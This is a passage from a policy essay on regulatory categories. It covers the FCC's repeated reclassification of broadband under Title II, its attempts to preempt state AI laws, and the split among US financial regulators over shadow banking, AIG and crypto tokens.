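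Besides affecting prices, a service's category helps determine whether the FCC can write privacy rules for it and whether a company that sells only that service has a federal right to attach its cables to utility poles. The category can also determine which agency regulates the service, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection in most industries, has no authority over common carriage. People who disagree about a single duty therefore end up disputing the category, and the rest of Title II depends on the outcome.

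### Basic and enhanced services

By the 1960s, businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the FCC had to decide whether these computer services counted as communications. It opened the first of three Computer Inquiries in 1966. In 1971 it separated communications from data processing and chose to judge mixed services case by case. Classifying them became harder as engineers put computers into both the network and the customer's terminal, so in 1980 the FCC replaced the 1971 test.

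The new test distinguished basic from enhanced services. A basic service, such as an ordinary telephone call, moved a customer's information from one place to another without changing it. An enhanced service, such as an online database, used a computer to alter that information, add to it, or let the customer interact with stored data. The FCC applied Title II to basic services and left enhanced ones unregulated. It also required telephone companies that sold enhanced services to buy the underlying transmission on the same terms as their rivals.

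These categories suited the dial-up internet of the 1990s well. A customer paid the telephone company for the call and usually paid a different company, such as America Online, for internet access. Transmission and processing came from separate sellers, so it was easy to regulate one and leave the other alone.

Congress put much the same distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which amended the 1934 Act. A "telecommunications service" offers the public, for a fee, transmission that doesn't change the form or content of the user's information. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications". The FCC had replaced its 1971 test when the test stopped working, but only Congress can replace the 1996 definitions.

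Congress built in some flexibility by requiring the FCC to forbear from applying parts of Title II that the agency found unnecessary. The FCC can therefore lighten the duties on a telecommunications service, but it has no matching power to add common-carrier duties to an information service.

Broadband soon made the definitions hard to apply, because cable and telephone companies began to sell the line and internet access as one product. A customer who mostly wanted to reach other companies' websites was buying transmission, but the same product included email, a home page and other functions that processed information. The definitions had no rule for which part determined the product's category.

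### Broadband outside Title II

In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable broadband was an information service. It reasoned that cable companies sold a single integrated product and did not offer the transmission inside it separately. A federal appeals court followed its own earlier, contrary reading of the Act and rejected the ruling, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005).

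*Brand X* depended on the meaning of "offer". Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a car dealer offers cars, but we would not normally say it offers the engines inside them. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizza to the customer's door does offer delivery. The majority found the word ambiguous and deferred to the FCC under *Chevron*. It added that an agency could depart even from a court's earlier reading of a statute, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. This allowed later FCC majorities to change the agency's interpretation.

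Later in 2005, the FCC gave telephone companies' broadband the same status. It still wanted to enforce some form of net neutrality, the principle that a broadband provider should treat all lawful internet traffic alike, and spent the next nine years looking for a legal basis outside Title II.

In 2008, the FCC ordered Comcast, a cable company, to stop interfering with its customers' use of the file-sharing program BitTorrent. The FCC relied on its "ancillary" authority, which lets it regulate something outside its express powers when it must do so to carry out a duty the Act gives it. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order because the FCC had relied mainly on general statements of policy and had not tied the order to any such duty.

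The FCC then adopted rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, and required providers to disclose how they managed their networks. It based these rules on section 706 of the 1996 Act, under which it must encourage the spread of advanced networks. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted that section 706 gave the FCC some power over broadband. But under the Communications Act, the FCC can treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service. A duty to carry everyone's traffic without discrimination amounts to common carriage, so the court struck down the rules against blocking and discrimination and left only the disclosure rule.

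After *Verizon*, the FCC could hardly adopt strong net neutrality rules without moving broadband into Title II. Many people wanted a ban on blocking without the rest of telephone regulation, but the statute had no category for that.

### Four changes in ten years

| Year | FCC majority | Vote | Category for broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Republican | 3–1 | Information service (cable only) | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
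| 2015 | Democratic | 3–2 | Telecommunications service | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Republican | 3–2 | Information service | The D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Democratic | 3–2 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

In its 2015 order, the FCC reasoned that people now bought broadband mainly to reach other companies' services, so providers were offering transmission. Providers also look up web addresses and store copies of popular pages close to users, but the FCC said these functions only helped the network run. The order banned providers from blocking or slowing traffic and from charging websites for priority. The FCC used forbearance not to apply many other parts of Title II, including advance regulation of prices. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2016), since the Supreme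 Court had already found the statute ambiguous in *Brand X*.

In its 2017 order, the FCC treated the same lookup and storage functions as an integral part of what customers bought, which made broadband an information service again. The FCC also argued that Title II had discouraged investment. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit accepted the new classification for the same reason it had accepted the old one. Judge Millett joined the decision because *Brand X* required it, but worried that the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service".

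The *Mozilla* court ruled against the FCC on one important point, the preemption of state net neutrality laws. The 2017 order had tried to displace these laws with federal policy, but the court held that the FCC could not do this for a service it had just said it lacked the power to regulate.

In 2024 the FCC moved broadband back into Title II. It argued that the pandemic had shown how essential broadband was, and that the agency needed authority over outages and national security. Industry groups sued, and the case went to the Sixth Circuit by lottery. By then, *Loper Bright* had ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, and the judges wrote that they could now end the FCC's "vacillations". In January 2025 they ruled that broadband was an information service, because a provider offers the "capability" of retrieving information even when somebody else stores it.

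Broadband worked in much the same way in December 2017 as in February 2015, but the FCC had a new majority, so technology does not explain these changes. In the earlier worked model, a bad mandate lasted until somebody corrected it, and the correction was permanent. Here the rule changed four times in ten years, counting the Sixth Circuit's decision. Each party saw its own changes as corrections, so the frequency of changes is a poor measure of how well a mandate is being kept up to date.

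But the definitions did stay fixed, and that made the reversals worse. An FCC majority that wanted a moderate rule had to use Title II, a category built for telephone monopolies, and then promise not to apply most of its provisions. Broadband companies feared that a later majority would withdraw the promise and regulate their prices. Net neutrality's supporters had equally good reason to fear that the FCC could do almost nothing about a provider's conduct without Title II.

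### Why Congress left it to the FCC

Congress could have ended the dispute by naming broadband in the Act and listing its duties. The two parties were sometimes close to agreement on those duties. In January 2015, Republican committee leaders circulated a draft bill that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid priority, as the FCC's order did a month later. In exchange, the bill would have kept broadband out of Title II and limited the FCC's power to add more rules. Most Democrats were not interested because they expected the FCC to adopt the same bans with broader authority.

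After the 2017 repeal, the positions reversed. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in May 2018 to cancel the repeal, using the procedure that lets Congress overturn recent regulations by simple majority, but the House never voted on it. In April 2019 the House passed a bill to restore the 2015 rules by 232 to 190, but the Senate's Republican leader refused to take it up. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022 but did not pass a net neutrality law.

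The filibuster partly explains this, as it did for the regulatory reform bills that Shapiro studied. Delegation also weakened the incentive to compromise. A party that controlled the FCC already had most of what it wanted, and the other party could expect the same after a later election. If the FCC had been unable to reclassify broadband, both parties might have found a compromise statute more attractive.

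Congress did act when it needed only a simple majority and one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. In 2016 the FCC used its new Title II powers to write privacy rules for broadband. Republicans repealed them in 2017 under the same fast procedure, which also bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. The repeal did not settle how broadband should be classified.

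### The case that the categories worked

Supporters of the 2017 repeal argue instead that Congress meant the 1996 Act to keep computer services free of telephone regulation, and that the internet grew because the law did so. They say the reversals began only when the FCC tried to put broadband in the wrong category.

In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies. In 1987 it proposed ending the exemption, but it dropped the idea the next year after computer users protested. Many Americans also paid a flat rate for local calls, so they could later stay online for hours without adding to their phone bills. Thousands of internet providers opened in the 1990s, and none needed the FCC's approval to offer a new service.

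However, these providers also depended on Title II. A telephone company had to connect calls to internet providers that competed with its own, and could not charge their customers more. The dial-up years are therefore much better evidence for light regulation of services that use a network than for light regulation of the network's owner. They cannot settle how to regulate a company that owns a network and also provides services over it.

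The basic and enhanced categories also aged better than the Audio Home Recording Act. The FCC wrote them in 1980, when few homes had a computer, and they still worked for the early web because they described what a service did rather than naming a particular machine. But the FCC did not anticipate a change in the industry's structure. AI law could have a similar problem if it gives separate duties to a model's developer and the company that builds a product from it, since one company may do both.

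### Did Title II reduce investment?

Much of the argument since 2015 has been about whether Title II made internet providers spend less on their networks. If it did, that would be a measurable harm from putting a new technology into an old category. The simplest comparisons disagree on whether spending rose or fell. The economist Hal Singer found that capital spending by the twelve largest providers fell by 5.6% between 2014 and 2016. The advocacy group Free Press, which supports Title II, found that publicly traded providers spent about 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before it.

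Both comparisons are weak evidence. A few large companies account for most of the spending, so the total rises and falls as they start and finish big upgrades. The totals also depend on accounting choices, such as how Singer treated phones that Sprint leased to its customers and AT&T's spending in Mexico. Industry spending rose in 2018, when the repeal took effect, then fell from about $80 billion to about $78 billion in 2019. The 2019 decline is little evidence that repeal reduced investment, just as the decline after 2014 is little evidence about the effect of Title II.

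More formal studies have also reached conflicting results. George Ford's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* (2017) estimated that the threat of Title II had cut American telecommunications investment by 20–30% a year from 2011 to 2015. It compared the industry with others that had followed a similar path before 2010, so the estimate depends on whether their paths would have stayed similar without the threat. Christopher Hooton's *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020) found that the rule changes of 2010, 2015 and 2017 had no effect on American investment. Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues' *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2022) used data from 32 rich countries and found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre by about 22–25%.

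The last result deserves serious attention because it draws on many countries, but most of them adopted net neutrality rules without anything like Title II, so it is evidence about net neutrality more than about Title II. Companies may also have responded to uncertainty about the rules instead of the rules themselves. A provider that expects the law to change after the next election has a reason to delay a project under either classification, and none of these studies separates that effect from the effect of Title II. A large loss of investment is possible, but the evidence does not establish one.

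There is also little sign that the repeal transformed the internet as its opponents feared. Providers did not start blocking websites on a large scale, perhaps because they had little wish to or because publicity and the states deterred them.

### The states take over

Several states passed their own net neutrality laws after the 2017 repeal. California's 2018 law was among the strictest, and a federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022. New York went further and required providers to offer low-income households a basic connection for $15 a month. Another appeals court upheld that law in 2024, reasoning much as the D.C. Circuit had in *Mozilla*. The law took effect in January 2025, and AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state. Providers had fought for years to avoid federal price regulation, and their success was part of the reason New York could regulate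 their prices.

The groups that had defended the FCC's 2024 order decided in August 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. Congress has still not given broadband a category of its own. A future FCC could try again and hope that a different court hears the case, but it would have to show that its reading of the statute was the best one. Federal policy, after being reversed repeatedly, may therefore now be frozen.

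The FCC is now looking for another way to limit the states. Section 253 of the Communications Act, part of Title II, stops states from prohibiting telecommunications services. In June 2026 the FCC proposed new limits on how much local governments can charge for permission to lay cables and how long they can take to grant it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) explains that the FCC would apply section 253 to any network able to carry a telecommunications service, even if its owner also sells other services over it. The proposal gives state regulation of broadband prices as an example of what might be unlawful. A cable industry group backed that position in September, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. The FCC's notice *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America* (2026) set a deadline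 of 5 November for replies.

This theory is easiest to defend for permits, because a city that refuses to let a company dig up a street also stops it from providing telephone service, while a cap on broadband prices does not obviously do so. The federal government can also bargain with grants, but when California agreed in November 2026 to take $1.8 billion in broadband funding, it maintained that it could still enforce its net neutrality law, as Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reported.

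### Using the Act against state AI laws

The Trump administration has looked to the same 1934 Act for a way to override state laws on AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the FCC evaluate whether those laws interfered with the agency's work. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, an analysis by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, suggests that the administration chose the FCC because no other federal agency had both the power to preempt states and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction.

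The FCC voted unanimously on 30 September 2025 to ask the public about state AI laws in two proceedings that were mainly about construction permits, one for wireless networks and one for wired ones. In the wireless notice, the FCC asked for "legal theories" of how it could preempt such laws (Bonner and Tate 2025, *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*), which suggests that it did not yet have a convincing one. The wired notice contained only one sentence on AI, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. Commissioner Anna Gomez voted for both notices but called the FCC's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best".

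Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) that the agency was exploring whether it could block "heavy handed" state rules, though experts doubted that it could. Carr pointed to section 253, which he has described as covering state laws that obstruct "modern infrastructure", but Public Knowledge points out that the section protects only telecommunications services. Broadband does not qualify as one after the Sixth Circuit's decision, and a chatbot that people reach over broadband is even further from qualifying. Mozilla suggests that if the FCC cannot regulate AI developers, it cannot stop the states from doing so.

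Public Knowledge goes too far when it adds that AI may no longer be an information service because it reaches users over broadband rather than "via telecommunications". Under the Act, telecommunications is transmission, and a telecommunications service is the sale of transmission to the public. Broadband still involves transmission, however it is classified. But the main argument against the FCC does not depend on this claim.

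In February 2024 the FCC ruled that calls using AI-generated voices fell under a 1991 amendment to the Communications Act, which restricts automated calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Public Knowledge's claim that the FCC had never asserted authority over anything to do with AI is therefore also an exaggeration. The ruling was a modest step, since Congress had already regulated the calls and the FCC only had to decide whether a cloned voice was artificial. No provision gives the FCC comparable authority over the companies that train AI models.

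The best argument for using section 253 concerns telephone companies' own use of AI. If a state restricted automated decisions so tightly that a company could not run its network, the law might effectively prohibit telephone service. The FCC has long treated rules that "materially inhibit" a service as effective prohibitions, and a federal appeals court upheld most of two 2018 FCC orders on local permits that relied on the section. Even on this broad reading, section 253 would not cover a state law that makes an AI developer publish its safety policies.

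The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued more broadly that the FCC should preempt sweeping AI laws such as Colorado's, along with state price regulation of broadband, because they would reduce investment in infrastructure. But almost any law that raises a company's costs could reduce its investment. A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the question about AI reached far beyond the FCC's authority and that, since businesses of every kind now use AI, the FCC would be claiming power over the whole economy (California Attorney General, 2025). They also complained that the FCC had neither defined AI nor named a state law that was delaying a network.

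In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws (Federal Register, 2025). Carr said the FCC would do so and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

The FCC's 90-day deadline was to run from the day the Commerce Department published a list of state AI laws it considered onerous. That list was due on 11 March 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had not published it, so the 90 days had not begun. In June, the FCC proposed rules that grew out of the inquiry into wired networks. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of those rules does not mention AI.

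The FCC appears to have gone no further by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the previous year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a proposed legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement. It listed no FCC proceeding.

If the FCC proposes a disclosure standard, it can point out that its disclosure rule for broadband providers survived *Verizon* when the stricter rules did not. But that rule didn't cover AI developers, and it rested on a reading of section 706 that the FCC abandoned in 2017. AI developers would also have reason to doubt that the standard would last, because even if a court upheld it, a new FCC majority could repeal it by a 3–2 vote.

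## Divided financial regulators, shadow banking and crypto assets

The FCC had to choose between two categories for broadband, but it administered both. The United States splits financial regulation among many agencies, so a new product's category also determines which agency supervises it, and some products have had no supervisor. Shadow banking grew in the gaps between these agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and crypto assets have grown in them since.

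### How the agencies multiplied

Congress created financial regulators one at a time, usually after a crisis, and seldom abolished an old agency when it added a new one. *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte 2023) notes that regulators tend to gain powers after failures and lose some during booms, the same cycle that Dagher found in financial history since 1720.

| Regulator | Created | Prompted by | Main coverage today |
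|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 1863 | Civil War finance | National banks and federal savings institutions |
| Federal Reserve | 1913 | The panic of 1907 | Companies that own banks, and state banks that join the Federal Reserve System |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | 1933 | Bank failures in the Depression | Deposit insurance and most other state banks |
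| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1934 | The 1929 crash | Stocks, bonds, brokers, stock exchanges and investment funds |
| National Credit Union Administration | 1970 | Credit unions' wish for their own agency | Credit unions |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 1974 | Volatile farm prices and growth in futures trading | Futures and most swaps |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | 2008 | Losses at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Those two mortgage companies and the Federal Home Loan Banks |
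| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2010 | Abusive mortgage lending | Consumer loans and similar products |
| State regulators | 19th century onwards | Various | Insurance, money transmitters and state-chartered banks |

Lobbying also shaped the divisions. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, and the next year insurers and state officials persuaded Congress to return regulation of the industry to the states. Futures, which fix a price today for something delivered later, began with crops such as grain. That is why the agriculture committees in Congress oversee the CFTC, while the banking committees oversee the SEC.

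Jurisdiction usually follows a company's charter, the licence that gives it its legal form. Labonte points out that two companies can therefore do similar business under different rules. Companies can also choose their regulator by changing charter. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions. The OTS was funded by fees from the companies it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid at least 12% of its budget, so the agency had a reason to keep those companies happy.

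The SEC and the CFTC began disputing jurisdiction almost as soon as the CFTC opened. In 1975 the CFTC approved futures on mortgage securities, which the SEC believed it should regulate. The two chairmen agreed on a boundary in 1981, and Congress soon wrote it into law. Futures on a single company's shares could have belonged to either agency, so the agreement banned them as a temporary measure that lasted until 2000.

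### A bank's work outside the bank rules

A bank borrows money that its customers can withdraw at any time and lends it for years. If too many customers want their money back at once, even a sound bank can fail. Since the 1930s the government has insured deposits to prevent such runs, and the Federal Reserve lends to banks that run short of cash. In return, banks accept limits on the risks they take. Shadow banking does similar work in the securities markets, without the same protection or limits.

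Money market funds took the place of deposits. A 1933 law led to caps on the interest banks could pay savers. When market rates rose far above the caps in the 1970s, savers moved to funds that bought safe short-term debt and promised to keep each share worth a dollar. These funds held about $3 billion in 1977 and roughly $3.5 trillion by 2008. Congress phased out most of the caps in the 1980s, but by then the funds were well established. The SEC regulated them under rules that, as Labonte explains, are meant to inform investors about risks and leave them to bear the losses.

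The funds lent much of their cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, so the deal works like a loan secured by the bond. Many of the bonds came from securitisation, in which a company pools thousands of mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the payments. A household's savings could therefore finance another household's mortgage without becoming a bank deposit.

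Suppose an investment bank owns $100 billion of mortgage bonds, bought with $5 billion of its own money and $95 billion of overnight repo. Its lenders advance $95 for every $100 of bonds, keeping a 5% margin of safety called a haircut. When they start to worry about mortgages, they raise the haircut to 10%. The investment bank's $5 billion can then support only $50 billion of bonds (5 ÷ 0.10), so it has to sell the other half at once. If the price drops by 2% before it finds buyers, it loses $2 billion. Its remaining $3 billion can support only $30 billion of bonds, so it has to sell still more. A 5% drop would wipe out all $5 billion, even if every homeowner had paid on time.

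Something like this happened to the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, when its cash reserves fell from $18 billion to $2 billion in a few days. In September, the Reserve Primary Fund could no longer pay investors a dollar a share, because it held a little over 1% of its assets in the debt of Lehman Brothers, which had just gone bankrupt. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week or so, and the Treasury had to guarantee the industry.

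Economists disagree about how much of the panic took place in the repo market. Gorton and Metrick, in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), found that average haircuts on securitised bonds rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. But their data came from trades between financial firms. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov reported in *Sizing Up Repo* (2014) that money market funds had lent fairly little against such bonds, and that asset-backed commercial paper, another kind of short-term debt, shrank by much more. In both markets, the lenders who pulled out had no deposit insurance.

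Estimates of shadow banking's size depend on what they count. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave figures in a June 2008 speech that add up to about $10.5 trillion in early 2007, including $4 trillion at the five largest investment banks, compared with about $10 trillion for the whole banking system. Economists at the New York Fed later put shadow banking's liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, but they counted the same money again each time it passed from one firm to the next.

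The SEC supervised the five investment banks as whole companies from 2004, under a programme they could leave at any time. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended it in September 2008, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. By then Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to takeovers, Lehman had failed, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

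### AIG and the statute of 2000

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the insurer American International Group (AIG), sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. By 2007 it had covered nearly $80 billion of complex bonds, many backed by risky mortgages. As the bonds lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, buyers demanded collateral that AIG did not have. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008. The government's total commitment reached about $182 billion, all of which it recovered, with a profit.

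State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies, but New York's insurance department had concluded in 2000 that credit default swaps were not insurance. The SEC and the CFTC had almost no power over the swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company because AIG owned a small savings bank.

Gaps in regulatory authority therefore explain only part of AIG's failure. The OTS had authority over the whole group but did not understand its most dangerous business. The OTS's director later told the official crisis inquiry that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large the swap liability was. AIG's insurance companies also lost about $21 billion by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage bonds, which was clearly within the state regulators' authority. An AI regulator with full legal authority but nobody able to test a model would be in much the same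 position as the OTS.

Congress had deliberately created the gap for swaps. The Commodity Exchange Act required most futures to trade on an exchange. If a court decided that a privately negotiated swap was really a future, the contract might be void, which worried banks with trillions of dollars of swaps. In 1998 Brooksley Born, the head of the CFTC, asked the public whether swaps needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected at once, and Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from acting.

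The Commodity Futures Modernization Act followed in December 2000. It removed most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's jurisdiction, stopped the SEC from requiring anyone to register them, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied. The worldwide market for privately traded derivatives grew from about $95 trillion in face value at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, though face value greatly exaggerates the money at risk.

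The 2000 law may have changed less than critics say, because the CFTC had already exempted most swaps by rule in 1993. But the CFTC could have withdrawn its own rule as the market grew. After 2000 only Congress could end the exemption, and it did so nearly ten years later, after a financial crisis.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and gave its work to the bank regulators. It required dealers to report swaps and to send standard ones through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which agency heads watch for risks to the whole system. According to Labonte, the Act did not reduce the total number of regulators.

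The Dodd-Frank Act divided swaps between the SEC and the CFTC. The SEC regulates credit default swaps on a single company, while the CFTC regulates swaps on a broad index of companies. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012 and with the SEC only in 2021.

The Treasury had proposed merging the two commissions in March 2008, but the Obama administration asked them to coordinate their rules instead. Under a merger, either the agriculture or the banking committees would have lost control over a rich industry that contributes to campaigns. Farm groups and futures exchanges also preferred the regulator they knew. Barney Frank, the Act's co-author, proposed a merger in 2012, shortly before he retired from Congress, but the bill did not advance.

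The Oversight Council can place a large company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. It designated AIG and three others in 2013 and 2014. MetLife persuaded a court to reverse its designation, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. The power still exists, so the legal gap is smaller than in 2008, but whether the council uses it depends on its members.

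### Would one regulator have done better?

Britain had instead combined nine bodies into a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and securities firms from 2001. In September 2007 savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that raised about three quarters of its funds in the wholesale markets. The FSA's internal review found that its supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough about this reliance on wholesale funding. A year later the government began a rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland that cost £45.5 billion. The FSA had jurisdiction over both banks. Its 2011 report on the Royal Bank of Scotland described the FSA's approach as inadequate and cited steady political pressure to keep regulation "light touch".

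Britain's experience is strong evidence that a single regulator would not have been enough. Supervisors in both Britain and the United States believed that large firms could manage their own risks, and politicians rewarded supervisors for not interfering. Several of the worst American failures also happened at firms well within regulators' jurisdiction. Citigroup, for example, needed a rescue even though both the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency supervised it.

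But Britain still divided responsibility for banks among three bodies, which limits what the comparison can show. The FSA supervised individual banks, the Bank of England lent to them in emergencies, and the Treasury controlled public money. The three were slow to agree on how to help Northern Rock. Britain split the FSA in 2013, putting bank supervision under the Bank of England and leaving conduct and markets to a separate authority.

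One federal office supervised Canada's large banks, and none failed. But thirteen provinces and territories regulated securities, and about C$32 billion of short-term debt issued outside the banks froze in August 2007. The boundaries between regulators probably helped determine where the trouble appeared, but its severity depended more on judgement and incentives.

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between agencies makes government more reliable, as a second set of brakes does for a car. If one regulator misses a problem 30% of the time, two that work independently both miss it 9% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and its miss rate rises to 60%, both miss the problem 36% of the time, which is worse than having one regulator. Overlap therefore helps only if both regulators stay reasonably alert and either can act alone.

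State and federal examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks in the United States. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state examiners applying the same rules. The rotation was fixed in advance, so the difference cannot come from federal examiners choosing weaker banks.

The collapse of Washington Mutual in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, illustrates the second condition. The FDIC had doubts about the bank months earlier and wanted a lower rating, but it lacked the authority to correct the rating in time. The OTS, the main supervisor, restricted the FDIC's access and resisted the downgrade until a week before the bank failed.

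### Orange groves and tokens

Crypto assets are digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some represent shares in a venture, some are used for payment, and some were created as jokes but are still traded. Under American law, the SEC regulates securities, the CFTC regulates derivatives on commodities, and the states license payment companies. Labonte notes that whether a token is classified as a security or a commodity matters because regulators have much narrower powers over commodities. The CFTC can pursue fraud in the sale of a commodity for immediate delivery, but it cannot require the exchange to register or to keep customers' money separate from its own.

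FTX, a crypto exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 and left customers about $8 billion short. One of its American subsidiaries stayed solvent. It traded derivatives, so it had to follow CFTC rules on customer money.

Most disputes over whether a token is a security turn on a Supreme Court case from 1946. The W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people from out of state, and offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit for them. The Court held that the arrangement was an "investment contract", one of the items in the statutory definition of a security. Under the resulting Howey test, a scheme is an investment contract if people:

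1. invest money
2. in a common enterprise
3. and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

The Court wanted a principle "capable of adaptation" to schemes that nobody had yet devised. It succeeded in that the test has applied to new investments for eighty years without an amendment, but its flexibility also left crypto companies unsure whether it covered their tokens. A token may start as an investment that depends on its developers' promises and later run on a network that nobody controls, and the 1946 decision gave no rule for deciding when that change has happened.

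The SEC first applied the test to crypto in 2017, in a report on an organisation called The DAO, and afterwards mostly through lawsuits, which critics called "regulation by enforcement". The crypto exchange Coinbase asked for formal rules in 2022, and the SEC refused. Labonte explains that lawsuits were a slow way to set boundaries because a company can issue a token without asking anyone, each case takes years, and a similar token may escape regulation.

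Judges in the same New York courthouse then disagreed about when a token is sold as a security. In July 2023 Judge Torres ruled that Ripple Labs had sold its token, XRP, as a security when it sold directly to institutions, but not when it sold to anonymous buyers on exchanges, who could not know whose tokens they were getting. Eighteen days later Judge Rakoff rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin had collapsed in 2022. In March 2024 Judge Failla let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed. Rakoff and Failla also rejected the argument that the major questions doctrine put crypto outside the SEC's authority.

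The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and the Ripple appeals ended that August, so the appeals that might have settled the disagreement produced no ruling.

### Stablecoins

Congress settled the legal status of stablecoins, tokens meant to stay at a fixed value, usually a dollar, in the GENIUS Act of July 2025. Under the act, stablecoins from a licensed issuer are neither securities nor commodities. Issuers typically back their stablecoins with cash and short-term government debt. The act requires them to hold full reserves and make regular disclosures, and it puts them under federal bank regulators or, for smaller issuers, approved state regulators.

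Stablecoins do, however, resemble money market funds. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents for a time because its issuer had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The GENIUS Act's reserve rules reduce that danger. But the Act also bans issuers from paying interest, and banks complain that exchanges can get around the ban by paying customers rewards for holding stablecoins. The old caps on deposit interest similarly encouraged savers to leave banks.

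The law will take effect no later than January 2027, and officials are still working out its basic terms. *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation #27* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that on 17 August the Treasury proposed a definition of what it means to issue or sell a stablecoin in the United States.

### The agencies cooperate and Congress does not

In March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC signed a memorandum on working together. According to the SEC (2026), they will define products jointly, share data on request and coordinate inspections. A&O Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Enter Memorandum Of Understanding To Promote Cross Agency Collaboration* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on the "regulatory turf wars" that the memorandum should end. *Documenting Harmony* (2026) reports that the two agencies may also share a headquarters. But the memorandum is not binding and does not change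 either agency's legal powers (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

Later that month the SEC and CFTC published a joint interpretation of the law, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which sorts tokens into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and digital securities. A digital commodity gets its value from a working network and from supply and demand, and is not itself a security. The examples include Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, the token at issue in the Ripple case. They also include LBRY Credits, although a federal judge ruled in 2022 that the company behind them had sold them as securities.

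The two positions can be reconciled. In the agencies' view, a token is like an orange grove, which is only land until somebody sells it with a promise to make the buyer money. The token can later separate from that promise, for instance once the developers have done what they said they would. According to Davis Polk, the most prominent question the document leaves open is when this separation happens.

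A later commission could also withdraw this interpretation. The SEC and CFTC say that it does not replace the Howey test and that they may revise it, and after *Loper Bright* courts do not have to defer to it. In August 2026 the SEC proposed a firmer measure, a regulation with two exemptions from registration and a safe harbour under which a token would not count as a security (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*).

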